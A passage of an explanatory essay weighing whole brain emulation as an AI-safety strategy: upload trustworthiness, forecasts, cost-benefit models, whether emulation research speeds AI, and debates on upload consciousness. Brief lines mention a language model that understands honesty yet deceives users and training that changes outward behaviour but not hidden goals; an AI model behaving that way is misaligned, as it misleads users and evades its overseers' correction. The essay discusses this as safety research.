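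### Would the person stay trustworthy?

The plan also assumes that the person was trustworthy to begin with and would stay so. Volunteers would have to accept certain death, an uncertain revival and possibly a damaged mind. One commenter on Dalrymple's plan expected them to be unusual people, some of them dangerous fanatics. Others replied that astronauts and mountaineers also take great risks for things they care about, and that 31 climbers died on Nanga Parbat before anyone reached the summit. People with a few weeks to live might volunteer too. The first commenter answered that astronauts expect to come home, and that the project could choose only from volunteers who were also able to do the research. This seems right, and it would leave a very small pool.

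An uploaded person might have no real body, live among copies of themselves, and have some control over the future of humanity. This situation would be stranger than anything in human experience, so people's behaviour in ordinary life is poor evidence of how they would act as uploads.

At the 2024 workshop, according to Rao, the Oxford researcher Maria Avramidou argued that successful emulations should start with human values, so nobody would have to specify them. But competition between copies could slowly change the population's values, even if no individual changed their mind. If some copies were more willing than others to duplicate themselves, their descendants would become more numerous. Avramidou thought people could shape the environment to reward cooperation with humans.

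Djbinder considers a language model easier to trust than an upload, because researchers can see much more of what happens inside it and will have spent far more effort on aligning and testing it. The first reason is weaker than it looks, since engineers could record every spike in an emulation and rerun the same afternoon a hundred times with different temptations. However, they would lack methods for interpreting the spikes, whereas researchers have worked on interpreting language models for years. A participant in the dialogue about Dalrymple's plan argued that uploads would be easier to trust, because we have long experience of people and can usually tell when something is seriously wrong with one. That would be an advantage if the upload were accurate enough for its faults to be human ones.

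### Do language models already know what people value?

Researchers could also study an upload, without putting it in charge of anything, to learn how a human mind weighs one good against another, and use the results to align other AI. This would need far fewer emulations, and they would not have to run very fast.

Djbinder doubts that uploading people is necessary. Language models have learned much about human values from human writing, and researchers can interview living people and run experiments on them without killing them. Values also differ between people, so one upload wouldn't be representative. An upload would be most valuable for predicting what someone would conclude after years of careful thought, but this is the hardest behaviour to emulate, speed up or check.

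Djbinder is probably right about general questions of what people value. But Park and colleagues found with their digital twins that language models predict what people say about their values better than how they act when money is at stake.

Knowing about human values is also only part of alignment. A language model could describe honesty perfectly and still deceive its users unless training makes it act on what it knows. Supporters of uploading want a system that acts on human values. Djbinder's point about language models doesn't address that hope, but the doubts about accuracy and trustworthiness do.

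Max Schons, who led the 2025 report on the state of brain emulation, took up the subject mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI. He writes in the Asimov Press essay that, given how fast AI is developing, he is less certain that copying human thought into AI would reduce them. He now values brain emulation more as a tool for science and medicine.

### When human emulation might arrive

Forecast dates for the first human emulation have moved later as people have estimated the work involved more carefully. For the two workshops in the table, the forecast date is the year of the workshop plus the number of years participants estimated.

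| Forecast | What would arrive | Date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| McIntyre, 2023 workshop | Human upload | 2028 | Under $100 million for the scan |
| Dalrymple, 2023 | Human uploads | Before 2040 | Unlimited funding |
| 2024 workshop | Low-fidelity human emulation | 2031 | $1–2 billion |
| 2024 workshop | Detailed human emulation | 2034, or up to 2039 if construction follows the research | $2–4 billion |
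| Schons, 2026 | First human emulation, probably generic | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars |

The workshop's participants called their figures ballpark estimates, and not all of them agreed with the figures. One of their working groups estimated that a comprehensive low-fidelity model of a human could take up to 20 years.

Schons's forecast is based on more work. He expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, if researchers first succeed with an animal that has fewer than a million neurons. His margins of error are very wide. The cost could easily be ten times higher, the mouse could take ten years longer, and the human could take 20 to 50 years longer. Even his late-2040s date for a human emulation is for a generic brain assembled from many people's data. The safety argument needs uploads with the memories and character of a chosen individual, which Schons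 regards as a further and more speculative step.

The field is also very small. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), everyone in the world who focuses specifically on brain emulation would fit in one workshop room. Djbinder estimates that spending on emulation is in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. A billion dollars would fund the field for decades at that rate, but such a small field would need years to train people and build laboratories before it could spend the money well.

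AI is advancing much faster than brain emulation. As of December 2026, AI systems can complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. The AGI forecasts that Sarma and colleagues reviewed centre on the 2030s, about ten years before Schons's date for a human emulation. An upload of a particular person would come later still.

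AI might narrow the gap by speeding up neuroscience. Participants in the dialogue on Dalrymple's plan expected AI to help most with image processing, then with modelling the tissue, then with designing microscopes, and least with running microscope factories. Sandberg and the others also worried that faster tools might worsen one kind of failure. If a simulation disagrees with a recording, the fault could lie in the program, the scan or the recording, or the scan could have left out something important. An AI assistant could check the first three quickly, but noticing that something is missing takes deep understanding of the field. Schons is sceptical too, because the work has dozens of interdependent steps, and chemistry limits the speed of many of them.

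### The case that uploads would come after AGI

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* goes further and asks how soon uploads could follow if AGI arrived tomorrow. Very capable AI could trace the neurons and design the experiments almost for free, but the physical work would remain, and most of it has to happen in order:

- Researchers would need 3 to 12 months to work out how synapses change, because neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature before anybody can experiment on them.
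- They would need 2 to 4 months to scan at least one mouse, emulate it and compare its behaviour with a real mouse's.
- Preparing, scanning and reconstructing the human brain would take another 2 to 4 months with tens of thousands of microscopes working in parallel.

These steps would take 7 to 20 months in total. Djbinder puts the extreme lower limit at about six months, at a cost of around $10 billion, but thinks more than a year is more likely. A careful team might also want to emulate a monkey first.

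By then, AI would have improved for another year. Djbinder argues that uploads would be too expensive to compete with it and that nobody would hold back better AI to wait for them. Uploads could matter to safety only if governments had agreed on a worldwide moratorium on more advanced AI that lasted long enough for somebody to build and use uploads.

Djbinder accepts that emulation could arrive sooner with spending on the scale of AI investment, hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but doesn't expect spending to reach that level. Supporters could reply that a government willing to halt AI might also be willing to fund emulation. This is plausible, but the funding would have to start years before emulation was needed.

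### What early research would be worth

Djbinder also estimates what $100 million spent on emulation before AGI would achieve. AI would soon redo most of the early research, so the money would bring uploads forward by only about 0.3 months. This helps only if the moratorium would otherwise have collapsed during that short time. If it has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, uploads take T months to build, and the early spending saves Δ months, the probability that the saving makes the difference is roughly

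V = hΔ × e^(−hT)

The second factor is the chance that the moratorium lasts until the uploads are nearly ready. V is small if the moratorium is very stable, because the uploads arrive in time anyway, or very unstable, because they arrive too late. V is largest when h = 1/T. With T = 12 and Δ = 0.3, the maximum is about 0.9%, but Djbinder uses 0.3% as a more realistic figure.

The remaining inputs are guesses. Djbinder gives a 10% chance that uploads are useful in principle and a 10% chance that politics then permits a moratorium, and generously assumes that uploads would reduce the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction by ten percentage points. The product is 0.3% × 10% × 10% × 10%, or a risk reduction of three in a million for $100 million. A $10 million project would do about five times better per dollar, and a $1 billion project six times worse.

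The formula is useful, but its result depends heavily on the inputs. Raising the two 10% chances to 50% and 30% would multiply the result by 15. The 12-month construction time is also hard to reconcile with a moratorium. That estimate assumes very capable AI does most of the research, and a moratorium strict enough to keep people safe might forbid such AI.

Suppose instead that uploads took ten years under the moratorium and that early research saved one of those years. The maximum of V would then be 3.7%, about four times higher, and early research would be worth more because AI would not have redone it. But a moratorium with a one-in-twelve chance of collapsing each month would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting ten years. Early research on uploads is therefore worth most to people who expect a long and stable pause, though such a pause would also leave the most time to do the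 research during it.

Djbinder's estimate covers only the transition to AGI and leaves out any later role for uploads, such as taking part in a long reflection on what humanity should do with its future. A delay of several years would matter much less for that purpose.

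## Whether brain-emulation research would speed up other AI first

Djbinder's figure of three in a million includes only the benefit of getting uploads sooner. The same research might speed up the kind of AI that supporters hope uploads will protect people from. To emulate a whole brain, scientists would first have to work out how its parts compute, and AI developers could use those findings long before anyone had a complete copy of a person.

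People who worried about advanced AI favored emulation at first. *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (Salamon 2011) reported that the vast majority of participants in a workshop at the 2009 Singularity Summit thought emulation would be a safer way to reach AGI. Opinion shifted at a two-day workshop that the Singularity Institute, a Californian non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, held after its 2011 summit. The participants put the chance of a good outcome at only about 14% if AI designed from scratch came first, which gave them reason to want an alternative. But they thought neuromorphic AI would probably arrive before a full emulation, because some parts of the brain are simpler than others and engineers would learn to imitate those first. They thought a push for emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time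 to prepare. Their best guess, offered with many caveats, was that humanity should not speed up emulation technology.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this kind of link a technology coupling, meaning that work on one technology tends to lead to another. He also noted that a world with emulations would still face a second dangerous transition, from emulations to AI. Mainstream AI researchers saw little connection between the fields. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked several groups which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to the book, 46% of the participants from AGI conferences included whole brain emulation, but none of the most-cited AI researchers did. If the second group was right, there was little reason to hope that emulation would lead to human-level AI or to worry that research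 on it would speed up other AI.

### Why partial emulations would come first

The fullest version of the worry that brain-emulation research would speed up other AI first is *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 essay by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on the mathematics of AI alignment. He objects to what researchers would produce on the way to a finished emulation, which he calls partial brain emulations. These are working models of some brain mechanism, such as a cell type, a circuit or a learning rule. A partial brain emulation could be a model of one neuron that stays accurate for a long time, and it need not talk or think.

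Researchers will probably have good models of some brain mechanisms long before others, because some parts of the brain are much harder to study. Small brains are easier to study than large ones, common cells easier than rare ones, and changes over milliseconds easier than changes over days. For this reason, Benson-Tilsen considers it imaginable but very unlikely that a project would produce no data for the first 95% of its work, while engineers built the scanner, and then deliver an entire brain at once. In that case, nothing useful could leak before the end.

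Some of those mechanisms could be valuable by themselves. People want an upload because it could do something that existing AI can't, such as improve its own mind while staying human. If an upload could do that, the project must have put a new ability into a computer at some point, probably well before the copy was complete. AI companies are better equipped than emulation researchers to turn such an ability into a product, and they could add it to a system that has no human values. Benson-Tilsen therefore thinks that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm, and that most projects that made progress would stop in that range.

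One commenter on the essay objected that AI companies are advancing quickly without help from brain research. The commenter argued that if governments ban advanced AI, leaked findings from that research would hardly matter, and if they don't, the companies will build it anyway. Benson-Tilsen replied that a ban would be harder to maintain if researchers kept discovering powerful algorithms, since regulators can't easily track work that needs only ideas and small computers. This is a good reply, but it is a problem for supporters of uploading, because their best case also depends on a long pause in AI development.

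The same commenter wanted to emulate flies, mice and small primates first, and doubted that a mouse emulation could ever become a superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen worried instead that somebody else could copy the method, enlarge the emulated mouse cortex many times over and train the result like any other AI. Nobody knows whether that would work, because nobody has a working emulation of a mouse cortex.

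### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Emulation researchers could avoid some of the hardest measurements by training a model until it behaves correctly. Benson-Tilsen objects that it is much easier to find a mechanism that works than to find the one a human brain uses. Some of the fly-vision networks that Lappalainen and colleagues trained worked but used a different mechanism from the fly's, which only recordings from real flies revealed. Researchers would have few such recordings from a human brain.

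A trained emulation might therefore match a person for 30 seconds and then drift, because learning rules that no human has would change its memories. Each gap filled this way weakens the reason for trusting an upload. According to Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supports AI safety research, suggested at a Carboncopies Foundation workshop that giving up part of an emulation's humanity might make it more capable. Anyone who cared mainly about capability would then have a reason to prefer the less human version.

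Benson-Tilsen adds that a team that combined brain mechanisms with machine learning would show AI companies how to do the same. This part of the argument is less certain, because if ordinary machine learning supplied most of the missing pieces, much of the system's ability would come from methods the companies already have.

### Secrecy and blind copying

A single well-funded project could try to keep everything secret until it had a finished upload. Benson-Tilsen doubts it could keep its work secret for the many years that would take. Scientists change jobs and take their methods with them, and just knowing that something is possible encourages others to try it. A group that did cut itself off would probably fail, because the problem is too hard for a few people working alone.

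Every practical proposal for copying a brain saves effort by modelling neurons, testing small pieces and simplifying what seems unimportant, and each of these steps involves some understanding of how the brain works. With a machine that could record the position of every atom, researchers could simulate the atoms without that understanding. But even this method would be risky to share, since tools that can copy a whole brain can also copy a small chunk of cortex, which other people could then train.

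Researchers might also leave out the slow changes by which a brain learns, on the theory that these changes are the dangerous part. Benson-Tilsen thinks this would also remove most of the benefit, because a copy that couldn't learn would offer little that language models don't.

### Byrnes's case for mapping the brain's drives

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make brain-like AI safer, agreed in the discussion under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* that a project aiming for a complete human emulation would probably produce dangerous abilities first. But he has argued since 2023 that connectomics is good for safety.

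Byrnes bases his argument on a distinction between the brain's learning algorithms and its innate drives. In his view, the cortex and a few other large regions run the general learning algorithms that make humans intelligent, and anyone who understood them could soon build superhuman AI. He thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem, deep in the brain, contain the innate drives. Some of these make pain bad and food good, and others lead to compassion and friendship. Byrnes wants scientists to understand the drives first and the learning algorithms as late as possible, because otherwise engineers might have a very powerful learner and no idea how to make it care about anyone.

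He expects connectomes to help much more with the drives than with the cortex. The cortex is fairly uniform, and biologists have already studied small samples of it in detail. A larger map would mostly record what one animal had learned, as a list of a language model's weights does, and would reveal the learning procedure only indirectly. The drives come from a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job. Researchers characterise about ten of these groups a year, so the rest would take centuries at that rate. A map of the connections could help them choose which groups to study first.

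Marblestone and Payne argue in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that the brain samples mapped so far leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. Mapping those structures might help developers design better reward functions, the rules that score an AI's behaviour during training. Developers now rely partly on people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which Marblestone and Payne think change an AI's outward behaviour but may not change its hidden goals.

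Benson-Tilsen is much less sure that connectomics alone would do harm, but he thinks that publishing a whole-brain connectome, which would include the cortex, would make parts of the brain easier to emulate. He also distrusts accepting slightly faster AI progress in return for safety insights. He thinks earlier AI safety researchers did this with bad results, and that funders could not tell in advance which projects would do damage. Byrnes agreed that the record was poor but thought people should still judge each argument on its merits. Their underlying disagreement is that Benson-Tilsen mainly wants to delay AGI, while Byrnes expects that delaying will eventually stop working and wants alignment researchers to be ready.

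Byrnes is probably right that a wiring map is a poor guide to learning rules, since a scan shows each synapse at only one moment. A project confined to the hypothalamus and brainstem would also avoid most of Benson-Tilsen's objection. Timing is the weaker part of Byrnes's case, because he imagines a basic human connectome in 2040 or 2050, perhaps later, and thinks AGI will more likely than not arrive within 20 years.

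### Can anyone copy a brain they don't understand?

In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), Byrnes says he would prefer uploading to work without reverse engineering, though he doubts it will. The upload would then be an unreadable mass of data that runs one kind, clever person and breaks if anybody changes it. People could run many copies but could not take the program apart to build something else. An upload made by understanding the brain would be a readable program with separate learning algorithms and drives, so somebody could give it ten times as much cortex and replace its drives with a wish to raise a company's share price.

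He believes that only the readable kind is achievable. One of his examples is breastfeeding. While a baby suckles, neurons in the mother's hypothalamus release pulses of the hormone oxytocin every few minutes, which makes the milk flow. Although biologists knew exactly which behaviour they wanted to explain, and the cells were unusually easy to study, it took about twenty years to get from the first key experiments to an explanation. In a model published in 2008, the cells coordinate by releasing chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and these chemicals spread through the tissue without crossing synapses.

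Another example is how animals learn to avoid a food that made them ill hours later. A new taste sets off chemical changes in certain neurons that begin within half an hour and fade after three to eight hours. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron responds only to the last few seconds would collect data that made no sense. Researchers emulating a brain would face many such surprises. If their simulation didn't match the brain, they couldn't tell what they had left out without knowing what the faulty part was for.

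If Byrnes is right, copying the brain without understanding it won't avoid Benson-Tilsen's problem. Wiley reports that Randal Koene, the founder of the Carboncopies Foundation, and Anders Sandberg reached a more reassuring conclusion in 2019, that emulation research might not help AI very much. Wiley suggests this is because researchers need to reproduce how neurons work at a low level without having to understand the brain's algorithms. But building fly models since then has required some knowledge of what a circuit is meant to do, as when Minnick and colleagues corrected the overactive Kenyon cells in their model.

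A commenter on *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* suggested avoiding the low-level biology. Researchers would film a mouse from all sides in a laboratory full of sensors and train a network to control a digital mouse until it behaved like the real one. A second network would learn to predict the first network's parameters from brain scans. This might produce a useful digital mouse, but it relies almost entirely on the gap-filling that Benson-Tilsen objects to.

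In Byrnes's best case for uploads, a complete human connectome already exists when scientists work out the brain's learning algorithms, so the uploaders could start almost level with everyone else. Even then, he expects uploads to exist for at most a couple of years before somebody builds brain-like AI without copying a person.

### What neuroscience has given AI

AI developers have not often borrowed from neuroscience, which weakens the worry. An appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, which djbinder wrote largely with Anthropic's AI model Claude, has a table sorting 20 major innovations in machine learning by how much they drew on neuroscience. Only two drew on it strongly, the idea of an artificial neural network and the convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns everywhere in an image. Five have a weak connection. The other 13 have none,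 including the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and the use of human ratings to train those models.

Even some of the ideas that AI seems to have borrowed from neuroscience appeared in engineering first. Engineers had temporal-difference learning, a method for learning to predict rewards, by 1988. Neuroscientists reported in 1997 that the brain's dopamine neurons seem to follow a similar rule. AI now does much of the work in connectomics, and Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect it to produce much of the further progress in mapping brains.

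Benson-Tilsen agrees that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience so far. He thinks this is because neuroscientists don't yet understand enough of the brain, and that it would change if an emulation project began to succeed. Jin and colleagues found a hint of this when a network with a fly's wiring steered a simulated fly better than an ordinary network with more parameters. But a fly's wiring evolved to steer a fly, so the result is weak evidence about whether brain wiring would help a language model.

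### About a day sooner

Djbinder's appendix also contains an estimate of how much $100 million spent on emulation would speed up AI. Let s be the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, S the yearly spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience in millions of dollars, and T the number of years until AGI. Neuroscience then contributes sT years of progress, and the $100 million is a fraction 100/(ST) of the spending that produces it. The speed-up in years is

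sT × 100/(ST) = 100s/S

T cancels out, so the answer doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress (s) | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of a year's relevant neuroscience (100/S) | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| How much sooner AGI arrives | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The central 3% averages very different possibilities. Djbinder thinks the most likely value is zero, but allows for a chance that machine learning stalls and neuroscience supplies the missing idea. A 20% chance per decade of a discovery that saves five years would make s about 10%, which djbinder considers generous. The spending figure is also uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the world spends about $0.5 billion a year on basic neuroscience. Using that figure would raise the central estimate to about two days.

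The largest assumption is that money spent on emulation is no more likely than other neuroscience spending to produce the crucial discovery. Benson-Tilsen would reject this, because emulation researchers have to work out how neurons learn, which most neuroscientists don't need to do. djbinder's breakthrough figures imply a 0.1% to 0.2% chance that the $100 million would produce the discovery. If emulation research were five to ten times as productive as average neuroscience research, the chance would be 1% and the expected speed-up about 18 days.

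Djbinder calls a day negligible, but the expected benefit of the same spending is also tiny. If each extra year before AGI lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, losing 0.8 days would raise the risk by about 21 in a million. That is seven times the reduction of three in a million that djbinder expects from the $100 million. More optimistic assumptions about uploads would raise the benefit to 45 in a million, which would exceed the harm. So even if the speed-up is as small as djbinder thinks, Benson-Tilsen could be right that the research does more harm than good.

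### Flourish

At least one company, the startup Flourish, is already looking in the brain for something it can use in AI. It raised $500 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Amazon founder Jeff Bezos provided about a fifth of the money. Flourish's founders are Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who earlier helped create the web browser Internet Explorer. The $500 million would cover well over a decade of spending on brain emulation at the rate djbinder estimates.

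Flourish says it aims to make AI use far less energy. According to the company, a server-grade graphics chip uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain to process information. It plans to equip a neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, small vertical blocks of cortex that may be the cortex's basic processing units. Benson-Tilsen quotes one of the company's neuroscientists describing the goal as "the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain. The company reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years, and in the shorter term plans a model that can keep learning, for use in consumer devices.

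Flourish doesn't need to copy a person, or even a whole brain. If emulation researchers found a cheaper way to measure how synapses change, the company could clearly use it. This supports Benson-Tilsen's claim that AI developers would use whatever partial results they could get, but it isn't evidence that a single algorithm exists. The Blue Brain Project spent almost two decades simulating rat cortex without finding one, although its main aim was to reproduce the tissue.

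Benson-Tilsen says his advice could change if Flourish had worked out the brain's learning algorithms but hadn't yet turned them into dangerous AI. In that case, an emulation project could reveal little more, and it might make sense to race for a human upload. Until then, he thinks Flourish's existence doesn't justify emulation research, because a talented team might find what the company misses.

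## Whether an upload would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person

A person can outlive their body by uploading only if the upload is conscious and is the same person whose brain was scanned. An upload is conscious if there is something it is like to be it, as there is for a person tasting coffee and presumably isn't for a stone. A conscious upload could still be somebody new who sincerely remembers a life that someone else lived. A safety team that only wanted research from its uploads might get it whether or not these conditions held, though what the team owed the uploads would depend on whether they were conscious.

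### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

No instrument detects consciousness, and scientists have no agreed theory of which systems have it. Philosophers disagree about whether the material matters. Functionalists hold that a mind depends on how a system's parts affect one another and how it responds to the world, so any material that can play the same role will do. Biological theorists hold that only biological systems can be conscious. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth separates functionalism from computational functionalism, the narrower view that running the right program is enough. Hopes of a conscious upload on a digital computer depend on the narrower view. A functionalist could still think that consciousness needs continuous electric fields or drifting chemicals, which a program can only approximate.

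The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, gives the best-known argument that uploads would be conscious. He imagines tiny devices that each attach to a neuron, learn to imitate it and then take its place, much as Moravec's robot surgeon replaced a patient's brain layer by layer. The argument runs as follows:

1. Devices can reproduce the input and output of every neuron exactly, and of any other part of the brain that matters.
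2. The person therefore behaves just as they would have without the devices, and goes on saying that they are conscious, until no neurons are left.
3. Along the way, the person's consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay.
4. It does not vanish suddenly.
5. It does not fade.
6. So it stays, and the finished upload is conscious.

Chalmers defends step 4 by dividing the replacement more finely. If consciousness vanished when technicians replaced one part, they could instead replace that part in ten smaller pieces. Consciousness would then either fade over the ten pieces or vanish at one of them, which they could divide again. If the loss remained sudden however finely they divided the parts, replacing a single tiny component could end all consciousness, which seems very unlikely.

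Chalmers argues against fading by asking what a half-replaced person would be like. They might experience colours only in black and white, or no longer experience sound while still experiencing sight. Yet they would describe a sunset as fluently as ever and believe that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it hard to take seriously that a conscious person could be so wrong about their own experience. He uses a related argument, in which control of a person switches back and forth between the brain and its duplicate, to conclude that an upload would also have the same kind of experiences as the original.

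The argument depends mostly on step 5. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, a 2026 paper that opposes functionalism, responds to a shorter version: replacing one neuron makes no difference, so replacing all of them makes no difference. By the same reasoning, taking away one grain at a time would never use up a heap of sand. Chalmers avoids this mistake by arguing separately against each way consciousness could be lost.

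### Could experience fade without anyone noticing?

According to Seth, the philosopher Ned Block objects that the argument assumes its conclusion. If consciousness depends on living tissue, replacing the tissue does change the person's experience. The person's failure to report a change is not evidence against this, because the thought experiment guarantees the same reports whether or not the experience changes. People can also fail to notice changes in their own experience. Some patients who have gone blind through brain damage insist that they can see.

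Those patients are an imperfect comparison, because they walk into furniture and make excuses, whereas Chalmers's half-replaced person would describe the room correctly. A commenter on *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers another defense of functionalism. A brain and an accurate simulation of it would come to believe through the same process that they were conscious, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the belief were true of one and false of the other. A critic could answer that the simulation has the belief only because engineers copied it from a brain in which it was true, which would explain the shared belief even if the simulation were not conscious.

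The replacement argument makes it seem strange to deny that uploads would be conscious, though it doesn't prove that they would be. Anyone who accepts that the devices are possible but denies that the upload is conscious has to believe that a person could lose all conscious experience while joking, grieving and answering questions about their feelings exactly as before.

### Simulated storms

The philosopher John Searle remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a storm to leave us wet, and asked why anyone should expect a simulated mind to think. He also imagined a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The pipes would copy the brain's pattern of firing, but Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. In *Can Computers Think?* he pointed out that,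 on the view he opposed, any computer running the right program would have a mind, even one made of old beer cans and powered by windmills.

Chalmers agrees that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but points out that a simulated computer is a computer. Wetness depends on water, whereas being a computer depends only on how the parts are organised, which an accurate enough simulation preserves. He offers the replacement argument as a reason to think consciousness is like being a computer in this respect, while Searle's comparison treats it as like wetness without giving a reason. Some functionalists add that simulated rain would feel wet to simulated people, but Seth rightly objects that this assumes the simulation contains somebody who can feel it.

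Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to state what a simulation would need to be conscious. They require the machine's own physical states to play the roles of a brain's states, so that altering the state that corresponds to one neuron changes the others as it would in a brain. In a weather model, by contrast, a number stands for air pressure only because a meteorologist reads it that way. They also require the machine's inner workings to match a brain's, which rules out a gigantic table with a reply for every possible history of inputs, even though it would behave just like a person.

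They conclude that if consciousness depends on organisation of this kind, any machine with the same organisation is conscious, even if people call it a simulation. They do not claim that any existing machine qualifies. But they argue that someone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious should identify what it lacks, and Searle's storm analogy doesn't show what that is.

### Integrated information theory and ordinary computers

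According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts affect one another as a single whole, beyond what they do separately. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures this. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch concluded in *Consciousness* (2014) that digital computers running faithful simulations of the human brain "would experience next to nothing". *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that a computer's circuits probably divide into many small units that don't form one causal whole, whatever software is running. Kanai and Ma cite a 2024 analysis by Findlay and colleagues, who argued that an ordinary computer could simulate another system perfectly and, if the theory is right, still not share its experience.

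According to integrated information theory, a silicon brain would be conscious if its physical parts affected one another much as neurons do. In Chalmers's replacement argument, the devices that replace neurons can be either chips in the neurons' places or programs on a computer connected to the brain by radio. If the theory is right, the chips could keep the person conscious, but their experience would fade if an ordinary computer took over the work, even though the person would say the same things in both cases. To be conscious, an upload might then need neuromorphic hardware with a physical part for each neuron and synapse.

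*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) calls integrated information theory a particularly strong form of anti-functionalism. Functionalists reply with the unfolding argument, which *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) discusses. A network with feedback loops can have the same outward responses as a larger network without loops, but according to the theory, only the network with loops could be conscious. Experimenters learn about other people's consciousness from what those people say and do. Since the two networks would respond identically, no such experiment could show that the loops matter. Defenders of the theory answer that healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience, and that nobody could do this for the network without loops.

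This is a serious problem for integrated information theory and an awkward one for many functionalists. A giant table of replies would pass the same experiments as a brain, and Kanai and Ma do not want to count it as conscious. Both sides therefore think inner causes matter, but they disagree about which ones. An emulation reproduces each neuron's influence on the next in software, while integrated information theory counts only the physical influence of circuits on other circuits. Nobody has proposed an experiment that would settle the disagreement.

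### Is consciousness a property of living things?

Seth himself thinks that consciousness depends on being alive. His essay for a general audience, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, sets out the case and won the 2025 Berggruen Prize competition. It starts from the theory that brains constantly predict their sensory signals and correct the predictions. Predictions about the outside world help an animal work out what is there, while predictions about the inside of its body, such as its heart rate and blood oxygen, help keep it alive. Seth thinks that emotions and moods come from predictions about the body, which would explain why they feel good or bad in a way that most sights don't. Each cell also keeps itself alive by continually rebuilding itself. A computer does nothing like this, so he doubts that it could feel anything.

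Seth says that he has no conclusive argument and that his is a minority view. He notes that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive. But all of those things are also made largely of carbon, which Seth doesn't think is necessary for consciousness. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. A functionalist could add that regulating a body is itself a function, which an emulation with a simulated heart and lungs would also perform. Seth would reply that a simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive, which returns the argument to Searle's point that a simulated storm makes nothing wet.

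He also sees a contradiction in plans for uploading. If copying a mind requires a very detailed model of the brain, that suggests that fine physical processes matter, and not just an abstract program. But a program that tracks the chemicals in every cell is still a program, so the need for detail may only mean that the program has to be long.

### Can a device do everything a neuron does?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes two versions of the biological view in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* In the first, metabolism or some other fine-grained process gives brains abilities that ordinary computers will never match in practice, so emulations will visibly fail to behave like the people they copy. In the second, such processes matter to consciousness but not to outward ability, so an emulation could behave exactly like the person it copies without being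 conscious, and no behavioural test would reveal this.

Much of Seth's evidence concerns whether silicon could do what neurons do. Some neurons seem to fire spikes partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their metabolism, and he infers that a silicon substitute would need a metabolism of its own. This doesn't follow, because a device would only need to work out when the neuron would have fired. An example from the philosopher Rosa Cao is harder to answer. Nitric oxide, which carries signals in the brain, passes through cell membranes, so replacement devices would have to detect it at an infeasible number of points.

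A complete emulation would only have to calculate where the gas went, not exchange real gas with living cells, so Cao's example is more damaging to the replacement argument than to uploading itself. If a half-replaced brain can't work, Chalmers can't use it to show what would happen to consciousness during gradual replacement, but the finished emulation might still be conscious. Chalmers could reply that a thought experiment doesn't have to be practical. Seth answers that we learn little about the actual world by imagining things that could not happen in it.

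Johannes Jaeger completely rejects the replacement argument in *The Cyborg Myth*, a 2026 essay that Flux also published as *The myth of mind uploading*. He compares the argument to the puzzle of the ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced one by one as they rotted. A plank has a fixed shape and job, and carpenters can change it in dry dock. But a neuron makes and maintains itself, its behaviour depends on its history and neighbours, and technicians would have to replace it while the brain was running. Jaeger argues that nobody could list everything a neuron might do, so nobody could know that a device was equivalent to it. Drawing on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, he adds that no simulation can capture all the possible futures of a living cell. He puts the chance that uploading will ever make people immortal at "basically zero".

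Some of these requirements are stricter than an upload needs. People lose neurons throughout their lives without losing their minds, so a device that was slightly wrong, or silent for a few milliseconds during the exchange, would not necessarily destroy the mind. Sandberg and Bostrom's looser standard for emulations doesn't require an exact match either. Jaeger is more convincing about the risk of leaving out something important, as the fly models do with neuropeptides and gap junctions.

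But he doesn't explain why a cell's ability to make itself should produce experience. He challenges functionalists to carry out the replacement and prove him wrong. If it changed how people behaved, that would support his view of neurons. Otherwise, he and Chalmers could still disagree about consciousness, because the patients would say they were conscious whether or not they were.

### One scan and two copies

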